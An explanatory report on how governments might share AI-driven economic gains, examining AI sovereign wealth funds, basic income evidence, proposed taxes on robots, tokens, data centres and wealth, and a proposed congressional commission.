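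Growiec and colleagues also argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, or the policy would stop reducing inequality. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows why. The government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed money, and a small group bought up much of the country's industry. But the restriction would probably be unpopular, and for a family, an asset it can't sell, borrow against or leave to its children is very like a basic income.

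In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in both AI companies and a broad range of other assets, according to The Decoder. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, arguing that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that taxes on the relevant companies could finance a basic income, Newsday reports.

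A fund that holds only AI shares works as insurance, because it pays most if AI succeeds and puts many people out of work. If AI disappoints, the fund pays little, but fewer people need the money. A broader fund pays more steadily but gives less protection against job losses from AI.

### How big the fund would have to be

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state, whose returns can pay for public spending or cash payments. If it pays out a fixed percentage of its value every year, the size it needs is

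fund = yearly payment × number of people / payout rate.

Paying $1,000 a year to 260 million adults costs $260 billion a year, which requires a fund of $6.5 trillion at a payout rate of 4%. The payout rate has to stay close to what the investments earn after inflation, or the fund shrinks. A 5% rate would require a fund of only $5.2 trillion, but a long run of poor returns would do more damage.

A basic income of $12,000 a year would require a fund of $78 trillion, roughly the combined value of all companies on the American stock market. So a public fund could pay a useful dividend, but not enough to live on unless share prices rose enormously or the state owned most of the economy.

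The largest proposal so far is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and a 5% dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people, children included. That would use the whole payout, leaving nothing at first for the health care, education and housing the bill also mentions. At a 4% payout, each person would get about $820.

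The bill is less clear about where the cash would come from. It bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund would depend heavily on dividends. Because private shareholders would own the other half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion for 2026. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none because they are spending their money on data centres, and they couldn't easily pay large dividends as well.

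Sanders's office also says that if the companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would still lose income. If AI shares fell by 77%, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, a $1,000 dividend would drop to $230.

### Buying shares, taxing in shares and mandatory stakes

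The simplest way for a state to get shares is to buy them. Sellers receive the full price, so investors have no reason to invest less. But the state pays for the AI profits the market already expects, and the public gains only if the shares return more than the money would have earned elsewhere. If the Treasury borrowed $6.5 trillion at 4%, the interest would cost $260 billion a year, as much as the dividend. The fund would have to earn 8% a year to pay both and stay the same size. If the government instead put $200 billion of tax money into the fund every year and earned 5% after inflation, it would take about 20 years to reach $6.5 trillion, which is too slow if Collins is right about 2028 or 2029.

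Sanders would use a tax that companies pay in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. The company would keep all its cash and machines, but each old share would represent half as much of the company as before. The cost would therefore fall on existing owners, including employees with shares and savers whose pensions hold them.

In theory, a one-time surprise tax doesn't discourage investment, because nobody can avoid it by investing less. But according to Newsday, this tax would also apply to any new company once its AI sales reached $200 million a year, so founders would expect to lose half of a successful business.

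The bill also taxes later share issues, which could do more harm. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund and half by private investors. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre and must give the fund the same number of shares. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion, the new investors own $10 billion and the old investors own $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The old investors break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice what it cost.

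The company could avoid this penalty by borrowing or reinvesting its profits. The bill would therefore push AI companies towards debt when lenders are already heavily exposed to them. It would penalise start-ups more than Google, because start-ups have no profits to reinvest and often pay staff in shares.

The state would also gain a lot of control over the companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority. Its directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's finances. That would appeal to people who worry about what AI companies might do, but it conflicts with the fund's other purpose of paying dividends. If the commission stopped a company from replacing 10,000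 people, it would protect their jobs but lower everyone's dividend.

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, called Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026).

The state can ask for shares in return for something a company wants, such as a subsidy, public land or a licence, instead of requiring a stake from every company. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Companies can refuse such a deal, so it deters investment less, but the state gets only as much as its help is worth to them.

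A mandatory stake that takes decades to build has to survive many elections, as Sweden's experience illustrates. In the 1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds controlled by workers. If a company's annual profits were 10% of its value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Business owners organised against the plan, the government passed a much weaker version, and the next centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s.

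Companies could also give shares voluntarily. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that Trump was discussing this approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). By Sanders's figures, the companies in his bill are worth about $14 trillion. Five per cent of that is $700 billion, which at a 4% payout would give each adult $108 a year.

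That wouldn't replace anyone's pay, and it might have drawbacks for the public too. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that fines a company it partly owns loses money on its stake. Voters who receive a yearly cheque may also become less keen on rules that would shrink it, and this problem gets worse as the stake grows.

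### Alaska and Norway

The two best-known public funds got their money from oil. Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund was worth around $85 billion in 2025, or about $115,000 for each Alaskan. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. The 2022 figure included a one-off $662 payment to help with energy costs.

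Alaska draws about 5% of its fund's value every year, enough to pay more than $5,000 a person, but the dividend has fallen because most of that money now goes to schools, roads and other public services. The state relies on it because oil revenue has fallen and there is no state income tax. A formula used to set the dividend, but the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that the formula didn't bind politicians. An AI dividend would face the same pressure, probably made worse by falling tax revenue from wages.

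Norway's fund is much larger. It held about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, or roughly $2 trillion, which is more than $350,000 for every Norwegian. It doesn't pay citizens directly. Under a fiscal rule, the government spends about 3% of the fund a year on average, through the ordinary budget. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which spreads its risks. It may hold no more than 10% of the votes in almost any company, so it rarely controls one.

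These funds show that a democracy can save a windfall and share it for decades, but they are weaker precedents for seizing half of existing companies. Both states already owned the oil or had a strong legal claim to it. The oil also couldn't be moved abroad, while an AI company can move its patents, staff and some of its data centres. Norway also built its fund while most Norwegians had jobs and paid taxes, so it didn't need to spend the money right away.

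### Could AI profits pay for a full basic income?

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be before its profits could pay for a transfer worth 11% of US GDP, or about $12,000 a year for every adult.

It assumes an economy made up of tasks, where machines can do 42% of them and people do the rest. It also assumes that AI never adds to the tasks machines can do and that nobody invents new work for people.

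AI then makes machines more productive at the tasks they can do. The model's parameter γ measures this productivity, with γ = 1 for automation before AI and γ = 2 for machines that are twice as productive.

The third step turns γ into income for the machines' owners. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.66. With Nayebi's other inputs, including the rates of saving and depreciation, the owners' share of GDP comes to roughly

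R = 0.14 × γ^1.5.

Finally, the government collects a share Θ of the owners' income, after a share c has gone on computing, energy, safety and other costs. The transfer is affordable if

Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ 0.11.

Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, the effective rate of federal corporate tax, and c at 60%. At those values, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If the public instead captures a third of the income through taxes or ownership, AI has to be only 3.2 times as productive. The table adds the owners' income that the formula implies.

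| Share the public captures | Transfer (share of GDP) | Required productivity | Owners' income (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 11% | 5.6× | 190% |
| 33% | 11% | 3.2× | 83% |
| 100% | 11% | 1.6× | 28% |
| 14.5% | 5% | 3.3× | 86% |
| 33% | 5% | 1.9× | 38% |

The case in the top row is impossible. The government would get 14.5% of the 40% that remains after costs, or 5.8 cents of each dollar. To raise 11% of GDP that way, the owners of automated capital would have to earn 190% of GDP, and nobody can earn more than the whole economy produces. The formula doesn't cap their earnings at GDP. So on Nayebi's central assumptions, no amount of AI capability would pay for the transfer. The public would have to capture at least 27.5% of what remains after costs for the transfer to be possible even in principle.

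Output in the model falls if γ rises while the number of machines and workers stays the same. So γ behaves more like a measure of how much the economy depends on machines than of how good they are, and "5.6 times as productive" shouldn't be taken literally.

These problems strengthen Nayebi's main conclusion that capability alone determines very little. The largest gains come from moving from low to moderate public capture, and full nationalisation adds less. Varying the cost parameter c over a plausible range moves the threshold from 5.6 to anywhere between 4.8 and 7.6. Economists normally count capital income after operating costs, so the 60% deduction may partly double-count those costs. Without it, the threshold would be about 3.0 and owners would need 76% of GDP.

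A monopoly makes larger profits than competing firms would, so the state can fund the transfer with less capable AI. If competition pushes prices down, consumers gain directly, but there is less profit to share. Nayebi says this doesn't make monopoly good, but it gives a government that relies on AI profits to pay its citizens a reason to protect the companies that overcharge them.

Anthropic's extreme scenario allows a rough check that doesn't depend on γ. In that scenario, capital owners receive about 55% of GDP, so the government would need a fifth of all capital income to pay for the transfer, on top of the capital taxes that already fund other things. A smaller transfer of 5% of GDP would take about a tenth, which looks feasible for an ordinary tax system.

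### What a large cash trial found

Even if the money could be found, a basic income might lead people to stop working. One of the largest American trials began in late 2020, when the non-profit OpenResearch, funded partly by Altman, started giving 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas and Illinois and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000. A lottery decided who got the larger payment, so later differences between the groups were very probably due to the money.

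In 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that people who got $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market than the control group, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Their other income fell by roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received, so their total income was still much higher. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

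In the first year, stress fell, mental health improved, and people had less trouble affording food, but most of these gains had faded by the second year. Physical health didn't measurably improve. These results are somewhat less encouraging than those described by Growiec and colleagues, who say trials have mostly improved well-being and income security, with limited effects on work.

The trial can't show what a permanent national payment would do. People who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs, though some may use it to take time off they couldn't otherwise afford. Three thousand people are also too few to change rents, wages or what their neighbours think of not working. Outside donors funded the trial, but under a national scheme many people would pay higher taxes, which could affect how much they work. No country has adopted a permanent basic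 income, so nobody has seen all these effects together.

Alaska comes closest, because everyone gets the dividend and expects it to continue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs in shops and restaurants. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, too little for most people to quit their jobs.

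The trial also shows what people do with extra money when jobs are available, which is not the situation Collins warns about. If AI takes those jobs, a small fall in the wish to work would matter much less, because the economy would need fewer workers. The hours participants gave up are a drawback today but might do almost no harm in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where nearly one in eight people who want a job can't find one.

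### Money without work

Ray Dalio doubts that it is good to give people money while leaving them with nothing useful to do, a common objection to all these schemes. A cheque does not provide the routine, colleagues and sense of being needed that people get from a job.

Good evidence for this comes from an experiment that Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had no work. Some got a simple paid job, some got the same amount of money without working, and some got neither. The job clearly improved people's mental well-being, especially men's, while the cash alone did not. Two-thirds of those who had the job said they would keep doing it for a while without pay.

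Refugees in a camp have very little else to fill their days, so the effect would probably be smaller in Ohio. Research on German workers also suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from feeling like a failure. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days and incomes hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. If very few people had jobs, being without one might carry less shame, though a 22-year-old wouldn't have a career to look back on as a retired person does.

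The best reply is that the objection shows that cash isn't enough, not that it does harm. Someone who has lost both her job and her income is worse off than someone who has lost only her job. People also keep a dividend when they take a job, so it can help them afford to do low-paid or part-time work they find worthwhile, whereas benefits that shrink as earnings rise discourage such work. To address the objection, a government could also spend part of the money on wages for carers, teaching assistants and others whose work people would still want a human to do.

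## Taxing AI, robots and wealth, and a commission to decide

A dividend, a basic income or wages for carers would all cost public money, and automation could reduce the main source of that money, taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from work. Payroll taxes supply about 36% of the total and the personal income tax about 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

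### What the Treasury loses when a machine replaces a worker

Suppose a company pays an employee $60,000 a year. It also owes payroll tax of 7.65%, or $4,590, so she costs the company $64,590. The company owes no payroll tax on a machine, so if one can do her job for $62,000 a year, switching saves $2,590, even though the machine costs more than her salary. Employers probably recover most of the payroll tax over time by paying lower wages, but hiring someone still costs more than she earns.

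The government loses more than the $4,590. The employee pays another $4,590 in payroll tax and, if she is single, about $5,000 in federal income tax, so her job brings in roughly $14,200 a year. Corporate tax wouldn't replace all of that. Even if the machine were free, the company's profit would rise by $64,590, and the 21% tax on that would raise about $13,600. If the machine cost $50,000 a year, the tax would raise only about $3,100. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because the machine's maker and the company's shareholders would also pay some tax, and the employee may find another job.

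Other taxes on capital are also light. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) cite an official estimate that new equipment that earns just enough to cover its funding costs will face a tax rate of about 6%. They assume a rate of 15% on owners' income from AI, after allowing for older assets, unusually high profits and evasion. The top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

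Total revenue could still rise. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a 15% tax on owners' extra income would collect about $1.6 trillion a year, roughly half the amount needed to make up office workers' losses. Dynan and colleagues similarly find that if AI adds a percentage point to annual productivity growth and owners receive all the gains, federal debt after 30 years is lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be. If well-paid workers share in the gains, it is lower by 94% of GDP. The worst case for the budget is so-so automation, because taxable pay disappears and little new income replaces it.

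Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo argued in 2020 that the tax gap leads American companies to automate too much, and estimated that the best mix of lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital would raise employment by about 4%. Governments can also narrow the gap by cutting taxes on labour, without taxing machines. Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ, according to Dynan and colleagues, but the government would have to replace more than a third of its revenue.

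### The choices

The summaries from AllMind AI mention taxes on robots, AI, assets and billionaires, along with changes to corporate tax. They give no rates and don't indicate which tax Collins preferred. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more options, from a water fee for data centres to a tax on layoffs. Most belong to one of six types.

| Tax | Base | Who mostly bears it | Main way to avoid it | Effect on investment |
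|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Machines that replace workers | Companies that automate, and their customers | Redesign or relabel the machine | Discourages automation, useful or not |
| AI use | Tokens or AI sales | People and companies that use AI | Run a model privately or abroad | Discourages uses that save little |
| Computing | Chips or data-centre electricity | Data-centre owners, then AI users | Build abroad | Discourages new data centres |
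| Corporate profits | Sales minus costs | Shareholders, and partly workers | Shift profits to low-tax countries | Small if companies can deduct investment at once |
| Wealth | Net worth above a threshold | The very rich | Move away or undervalue assets | Small if it happens once, larger if yearly |
| Consumption | Household spending | Everyone who spends, including pensioners | Buy abroad or off the books | Small |

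### What counts as a robot

A robot tax could close the gap directly. An employer that replaced the $60,000 employee with a machine would owe $4,590 a year for it. But the law would first have to define a robot. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

The robot industry counts a machine as a robot if users can reprogram it and it moves along at least three axes. If Congress taxed robots under that definition, manufacturers would sell two-axis machines wherever two axes were enough. A tax per robot would favour one large machine with six arms over six small machines. Neither tax would apply to the software that displaces office workers, who in Collins's account are affected first.

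Congress could instead tax any technology that replaces a worker, but then officials would have to work out who would have had a job without it. A factory that buys robots and dismisses 50 people has clearly replaced them, but lost jobs are harder to identify when a new factory opens with robots instead of hiring 50 people. The new factory dismisses nobody, yet it may take customers from an older one until that one closes.

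Removing tax breaks is easier than inventing a tax. In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Many people called this the first robot tax, though no company paid anything for owning a robot. According to the Tax Foundation, a critic of robot taxes, a report by Bernie Sanders recommends both ending full deductions for equipment investment and adding excise taxes on automating technology. Ending the deductions would also raise the cost of other equipment, such as tractors and hospital scanners.

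### Taxing AI by the token

Tokens, the fragments of words and other data that a language model processes, are easier to count than robots because AI companies already bill many customers by the token. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend a surcharge on token use, collected at the point of sale, so an American customer would pay it even if the data centre were in another country.

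Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token charges, with the money reserved for displaced workers. The AI Daily Brief notes that this rate is close to what employers pay in payroll taxes. But the amounts raised may differ, because a token tax collects less for each lost job as AI gets cheaper. The AI agent in the Citrini scenario costs $2,400 a year, so a 10% surcharge would raise $240. Matching $4,590 in payroll tax would take a 191% rate.

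In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% levy on AI revenue and acknowledged that it wasn't in his economic interest. For such a levy to pay every American adult $1,000 a year, AI companies would need annual sales of about $8.7 trillion, more than a quarter of US GDP.

Peter McCrory of Anthropic sees a different purpose for a token tax. At Harvard he compared it to taxes on carbon or tobacco and described it as a way to discourage excessive adoption, 赵 reports. Such a tax can succeed even if it raises little money.

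A token tax can stop the automation that saves firms the least money while still allowing the kind that saves the most. In the earlier example of ten competing firms, each firm gained $8,250 by replacing a worker with AI that cost $40,000, but all ten lost out if they all did it. A token tax of 21% would add $8,400 to the cost of the AI, so no firm would make the switch. If the AI cost only $15,000, the tax would add $3,150 and the firms would still automate, but at that price their owners would be better off.

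The comparison with carbon is also weaker because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, whereas a token may be used to replace a paralegal or to help a nurse check a dose. A token tax would apply to both uses. If it applied only to uses that replace people, officials would again have to decide which uses those were.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumers' use of AI and exempt businesses, which is standard advice for raising revenue. If every company in a supply chain paid the tax, it would build up in the price of the final product, and companies would use AI less even where it made them more productive. But businesses are the ones that replace workers, so the exemption would remove nearly all of the deterrent McCrory wants. Congress would have to choose whether raising revenue or discouraging the replacement of workers mattered more.

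A bill by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combines deterrence with public jobs. His *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on large AI companies based on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. A company couldn't avoid the tax by bundling free tokens with another product or relabelling its charges. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in house-building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In The American Prospect, Casar cites the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression, as the inspiration.

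The bill is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs one buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. The bill would instead charge the company if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, which again requires proof that AI replaced someone. Linking the tax to unemployment has the same drawback as linking a dividend to it, because the tax would also rise in ordinary recessions.

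The bill, H.R. 10044, dates from early August 2026. The US House of Representatives referred it to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, and it hasn't become law.

### Data centres, and the case against taxing growth

Electricity is easier to measure than robots or tokens. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in August to tax data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, Thomson Reuters reports. That estimate implies taxed use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, about what American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants an excise tax on data-centre energy, though Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes these plans as ideas some progressives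 are floating. An electricity tax would also apply to data centres that stream films or process bank payments.

Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing and robots for now. They compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, because it would slow the growth that funds everything else. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a tax that slowed the building of data centres could also hurt the workers it was meant to protect, because whether the average wage rises or falls depends on how quickly investors can add machines.

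The Cato Institute (2026) also argues that capital raises wages, and cites a review in which 1% more capital per worker raises pay by about 3%. That number is hard to believe, because the increase is about 0.4% in the standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1. More capital raises wages only as long as the new machines don't take over people's tasks.

AI companies also benefit from special tax treatment. Ramzanali notes that many states exempt data centres from sales tax. Ending that exemption would slow investment somewhat, but data centres would then pay sales tax on their equipment, like other businesses that pay it.

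### Profits and windfalls

A tax on corporate profits doesn't require anyone to define AI. Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are profitable, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4% and Alphabet's was 7.9%, compared with the official rate of 21%.

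Those low rates are partly temporary. Under "bonus depreciation", a company deducts the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. If it earns $100 billion and spends $90 billion on servers, it pays tax on only $10 billion. It can't deduct those servers again in later years, so its tax rises once it buys fewer.

The deduction keeps the tax from discouraging ordinary investment, an advantage that critics of the tax break tend to overlook. When a company deducts a $100 server, it saves $21 in tax, so the government in effect pays 21% of the cost and later takes 21% of the income. The tax therefore doesn't change whether a server is worth buying, even when the decision is close, and it falls only on unusually high returns. Wages are fully deductible too, so this part of the tax system treats people and machines alike. A company that also borrows the money and deducts the interest gets a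 subsidy, which Congress could end without discouraging ordinary investment.

Tax avoidance is a bigger weakness. An AI company can register its patents in a low-tax country and have its American business pay to use them. Congress could raise the rate, but that would also increase the reward for moving profits abroad.

Alap Shah, who had the idea behind the Citrini scenario, wants governments to consider taxing windfall gains from AI, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Citrini Research Warns of AI-Driven Economic Disruption and Calls for AI Tax*. In principle, taxing a windfall does no harm because nobody needed that income as a reason to invest, but it is hard to separate a windfall from the return on a risky bet that succeeded. Investors who expect governments to tax the winners and ignore the losers will make fewer such bets. Much of the AI windfall so far has also come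 as higher share prices, which a profits tax doesn't cover.

### Wealth and the California vote

Owners generally pay no income tax on share-price gains until they sell. A founder whose stake rises from $1 billion to $10 billion owes nothing on the gain if she keeps the shares, and if she dies still owning them, her heirs can sell without paying tax on that gain. Amodei has suggested raising the capital gains tax to pay for a basic income, Fortune reports. A higher rate would give owners another reason not to sell, unless Congress ended the exemption at death.

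People owe a wealth tax whether or not they sell their assets. Its effect on saving depends heavily on whether people expect to pay it again. If investments earn 7% a year, an annual tax of 2% of their value takes 29% of the return, and one of 5% takes 71%. A one-off tax on existing wealth takes nothing from future returns, provided investors believe it won't be repeated.

In November 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a proposed one-off tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund health care. The tax excluded most property and pensions, according to *Proposition 40* in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide. It applied to anyone who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so that people couldn't avoid it by leaving before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to that rule.

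ITEP, a tax research institute, estimated that the tax would raise $100 billion. The official estimate, in the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40*, was tens of billions of dollars, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax from billionaires. On those figures, the lost income tax would have taken decades to exceed the revenue raised, but the state would have had to find other money for health care once that one-off revenue ran out.

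Voters rejected the measure, with 52% against. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets and which only another ballot measure can undo, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. The health workers' union behind the tax intends to try again in 2028, but would now have to overturn the ban as well.

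Taxes on high incomes did better in 2026. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for high earners, including 8.4% above $1 million. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also passed new taxes on incomes above $1 million. Even California's voters extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000. None of these measures was mainly about AI, and the spending in California makes its result hard to interpret. Still, taxes on rich people's income seem to win support more easily than taxes on their wealth.

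A federal wealth tax would also face a constitutional challenge. Dynan and colleagues cite the tax scholar Zachary Liscow, who would avoid that challenge by raising existing income and corporate tax rates and ending the exemption at death.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to replace much of the revenue from taxes on work. McCrory also mentioned this as a possibility if the labour share falls. The United States has no national sales tax, and a 5% tax on half of household spending would raise about $530 billion a year, twice the cost of a $1,000 payment to every adult.

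The usual objection to taxing spending is that poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do. Suppose a laid-off worker spends her whole income of $30,000, and an owner receives $1 million and spends $200,000. A 10% tax on spending takes $3,000 from the worker, or 10% of her income, and $20,000 from the owner, or 2%. If the government sends each of them $3,000, the worker pays nothing overall and the owner pays $17,000. The government could also tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with spending.

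The owner's other $800,000 remains untaxed until she spends it. That protects investment, but it also lets fortunes and the influence that comes with them keep growing. Korinek and Lockwood describe a more distant case in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Little of that income would reach people as wages or spending, so the two economists would tax the AI systems' accumulation of resources directly.

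### A commission to decide

Collins wanted a bipartisan commission of Congress to turn such choices into coordinated recommendations, according to AllMind AI. In the same month as his warning, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced a bill for one, the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*.

Under the bill, the majority party's leaders in each chamber would choose three voting members and the minority leader would choose two. Four of these ten would be sitting members of Congress and six would be experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. The commission would have a budget of $5.25 million and could compel witnesses to testify.

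After seven months, the commission would publish estimates of how AI will change employment in each detailed industry category over five and ten years, along with its confidence in them. It would also estimate federal revenue and comment on whether AI is likely to raise or lower it. After 13 months, it would recommend laws on taxation, unemployment insurance and retraining, among other subjects.

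There are about a thousand of those industry categories, and the best-informed forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI could do everyone's job, so the employment estimates would be mostly guesswork. The revenue estimates could be more useful. A commission could also choose a measure of job loss that both parties accept, or test which definition of AI use is hardest to evade. But its research couldn't settle how much owners should give up, which is a matter of values and bargaining power.

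The closest precedent is the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress created in 1964, when many Americans feared that machines would cause mass unemployment. It reported in 1966 that automation displaced particular workers but that weak demand explained most of the unemployment of the time, which was a good diagnosis. It recommended public jobs and a guaranteed minimum income. By then unemployment was about 4% and the sense of emergency had passed, and Congress never enacted the minimum income.

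Alan Greenspan's commission on Social Security had better timing. It reported in January 1983, when the retirement fund was months from being unable to pay benefits on time, and a package of tax increases and benefit cuts became law in April. The White House and leading Democrats did much of the bargaining in private, and the commission gave both sides political cover. The deficit commission of 2010 had no such deadline. Its plan needed the support of 14 of its 18 members but got only 11, and Congress never adopted it.

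Nearly every member of Congress opposed closing military bases in their own district, so Congress had an independent commission draw up a list of closures. The closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list, and it rejected none of the five lists between 1988 and 2005. Congress is unlikely to give up that much control over taxes, but it could promise a vote on a tax commission's plan.

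The Warner and Rounds bill includes no such promise. It calls for "consensus" recommendations but lets a simple majority approve them. A party that controlled both chambers would choose six of the ten voting members and could outvote the other side. A plan passed that way would have little chance of surviving the next election.

A House version dates from April 2026 and has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan (2026), which tracks legislation, lists it as referred to five committees. Neither version has become law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then, including the tax proposals, will have to start again. If the next Congress created the commission in its first month, the final report would be due in February 2028, at the start of the period in which Collins expects robots to reach manual work.

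## Whether this would end capitalism

Collins thought capitalism and democracy would both be at risk if governments didn't act. AllMind AI's summaries don't describe how either would end, and "the end of capitalism" could mean at least four things.

### Four endings

Markets could stop working because too few people can afford to buy anything. Private ownership could survive in an economy where few people earn a living by working. Voters could replace private ownership with another system. Or a small group of owners could take control of the state.

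| Ending | Private ownership | Do most people live by work? | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few buyers | Survives, but earns little | No | Could survive |
| Owners without workers | Survives | No | Could survive |
| Voters replace the system | Mostly ends | Perhaps | Could survive |
| Owners capture the state | Survives for favoured owners | Perhaps | Ends, perhaps in all but name |

Capture fits Collins's concern best because it is the only ending that necessarily destroys democracy. It also damages capitalism if the favoured owners can shut out competitors. A vote for public ownership would end capitalism democratically, though a revolution or an elected strongman could end both capitalism and democracy. An economy of owners without workers might be pleasant if everyone had a decent income. Collins's dividend and public stakes are meant to help provide that income.

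Lost jobs and lower pay alone would not lead to any of these endings. Markets would run out of buyers only if investors, foreign customers and governments also failed to spend enough. An economy without workers would require machines that do nearly everything, and even in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, nearly nine in ten people who want a job have one. Whether voters replace the system or owners capture it depends on politics, which the economic argument doesn't cover.

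### Could profits disappear?

The economist L. Randall Wray, in *Minsky’s Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, a talk for the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, takes the idea of too few buyers to its limit. He starts from an equation that Hyman Minsky, an American economist who studied financial crises, borrowed from Michał Kalecki. If workers spend everything they earn,

total profits = investment + owners' consumption.

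Suppose bakeries pay their workers $60, and oven makers pay theirs $40 and sell the ovens to the bakeries for $40. The workers spend all $100 on bread, so the bakeries take in $40 more than they pay in wages. If robots then replace the oven workers, the bakeries sell only $60 of bread, which only covers their wages, and their profit is gone. Wray concludes that if robots made everything, including other robots, profits would come only from what owners spent on themselves, and any saving by owners would reduce those profits.

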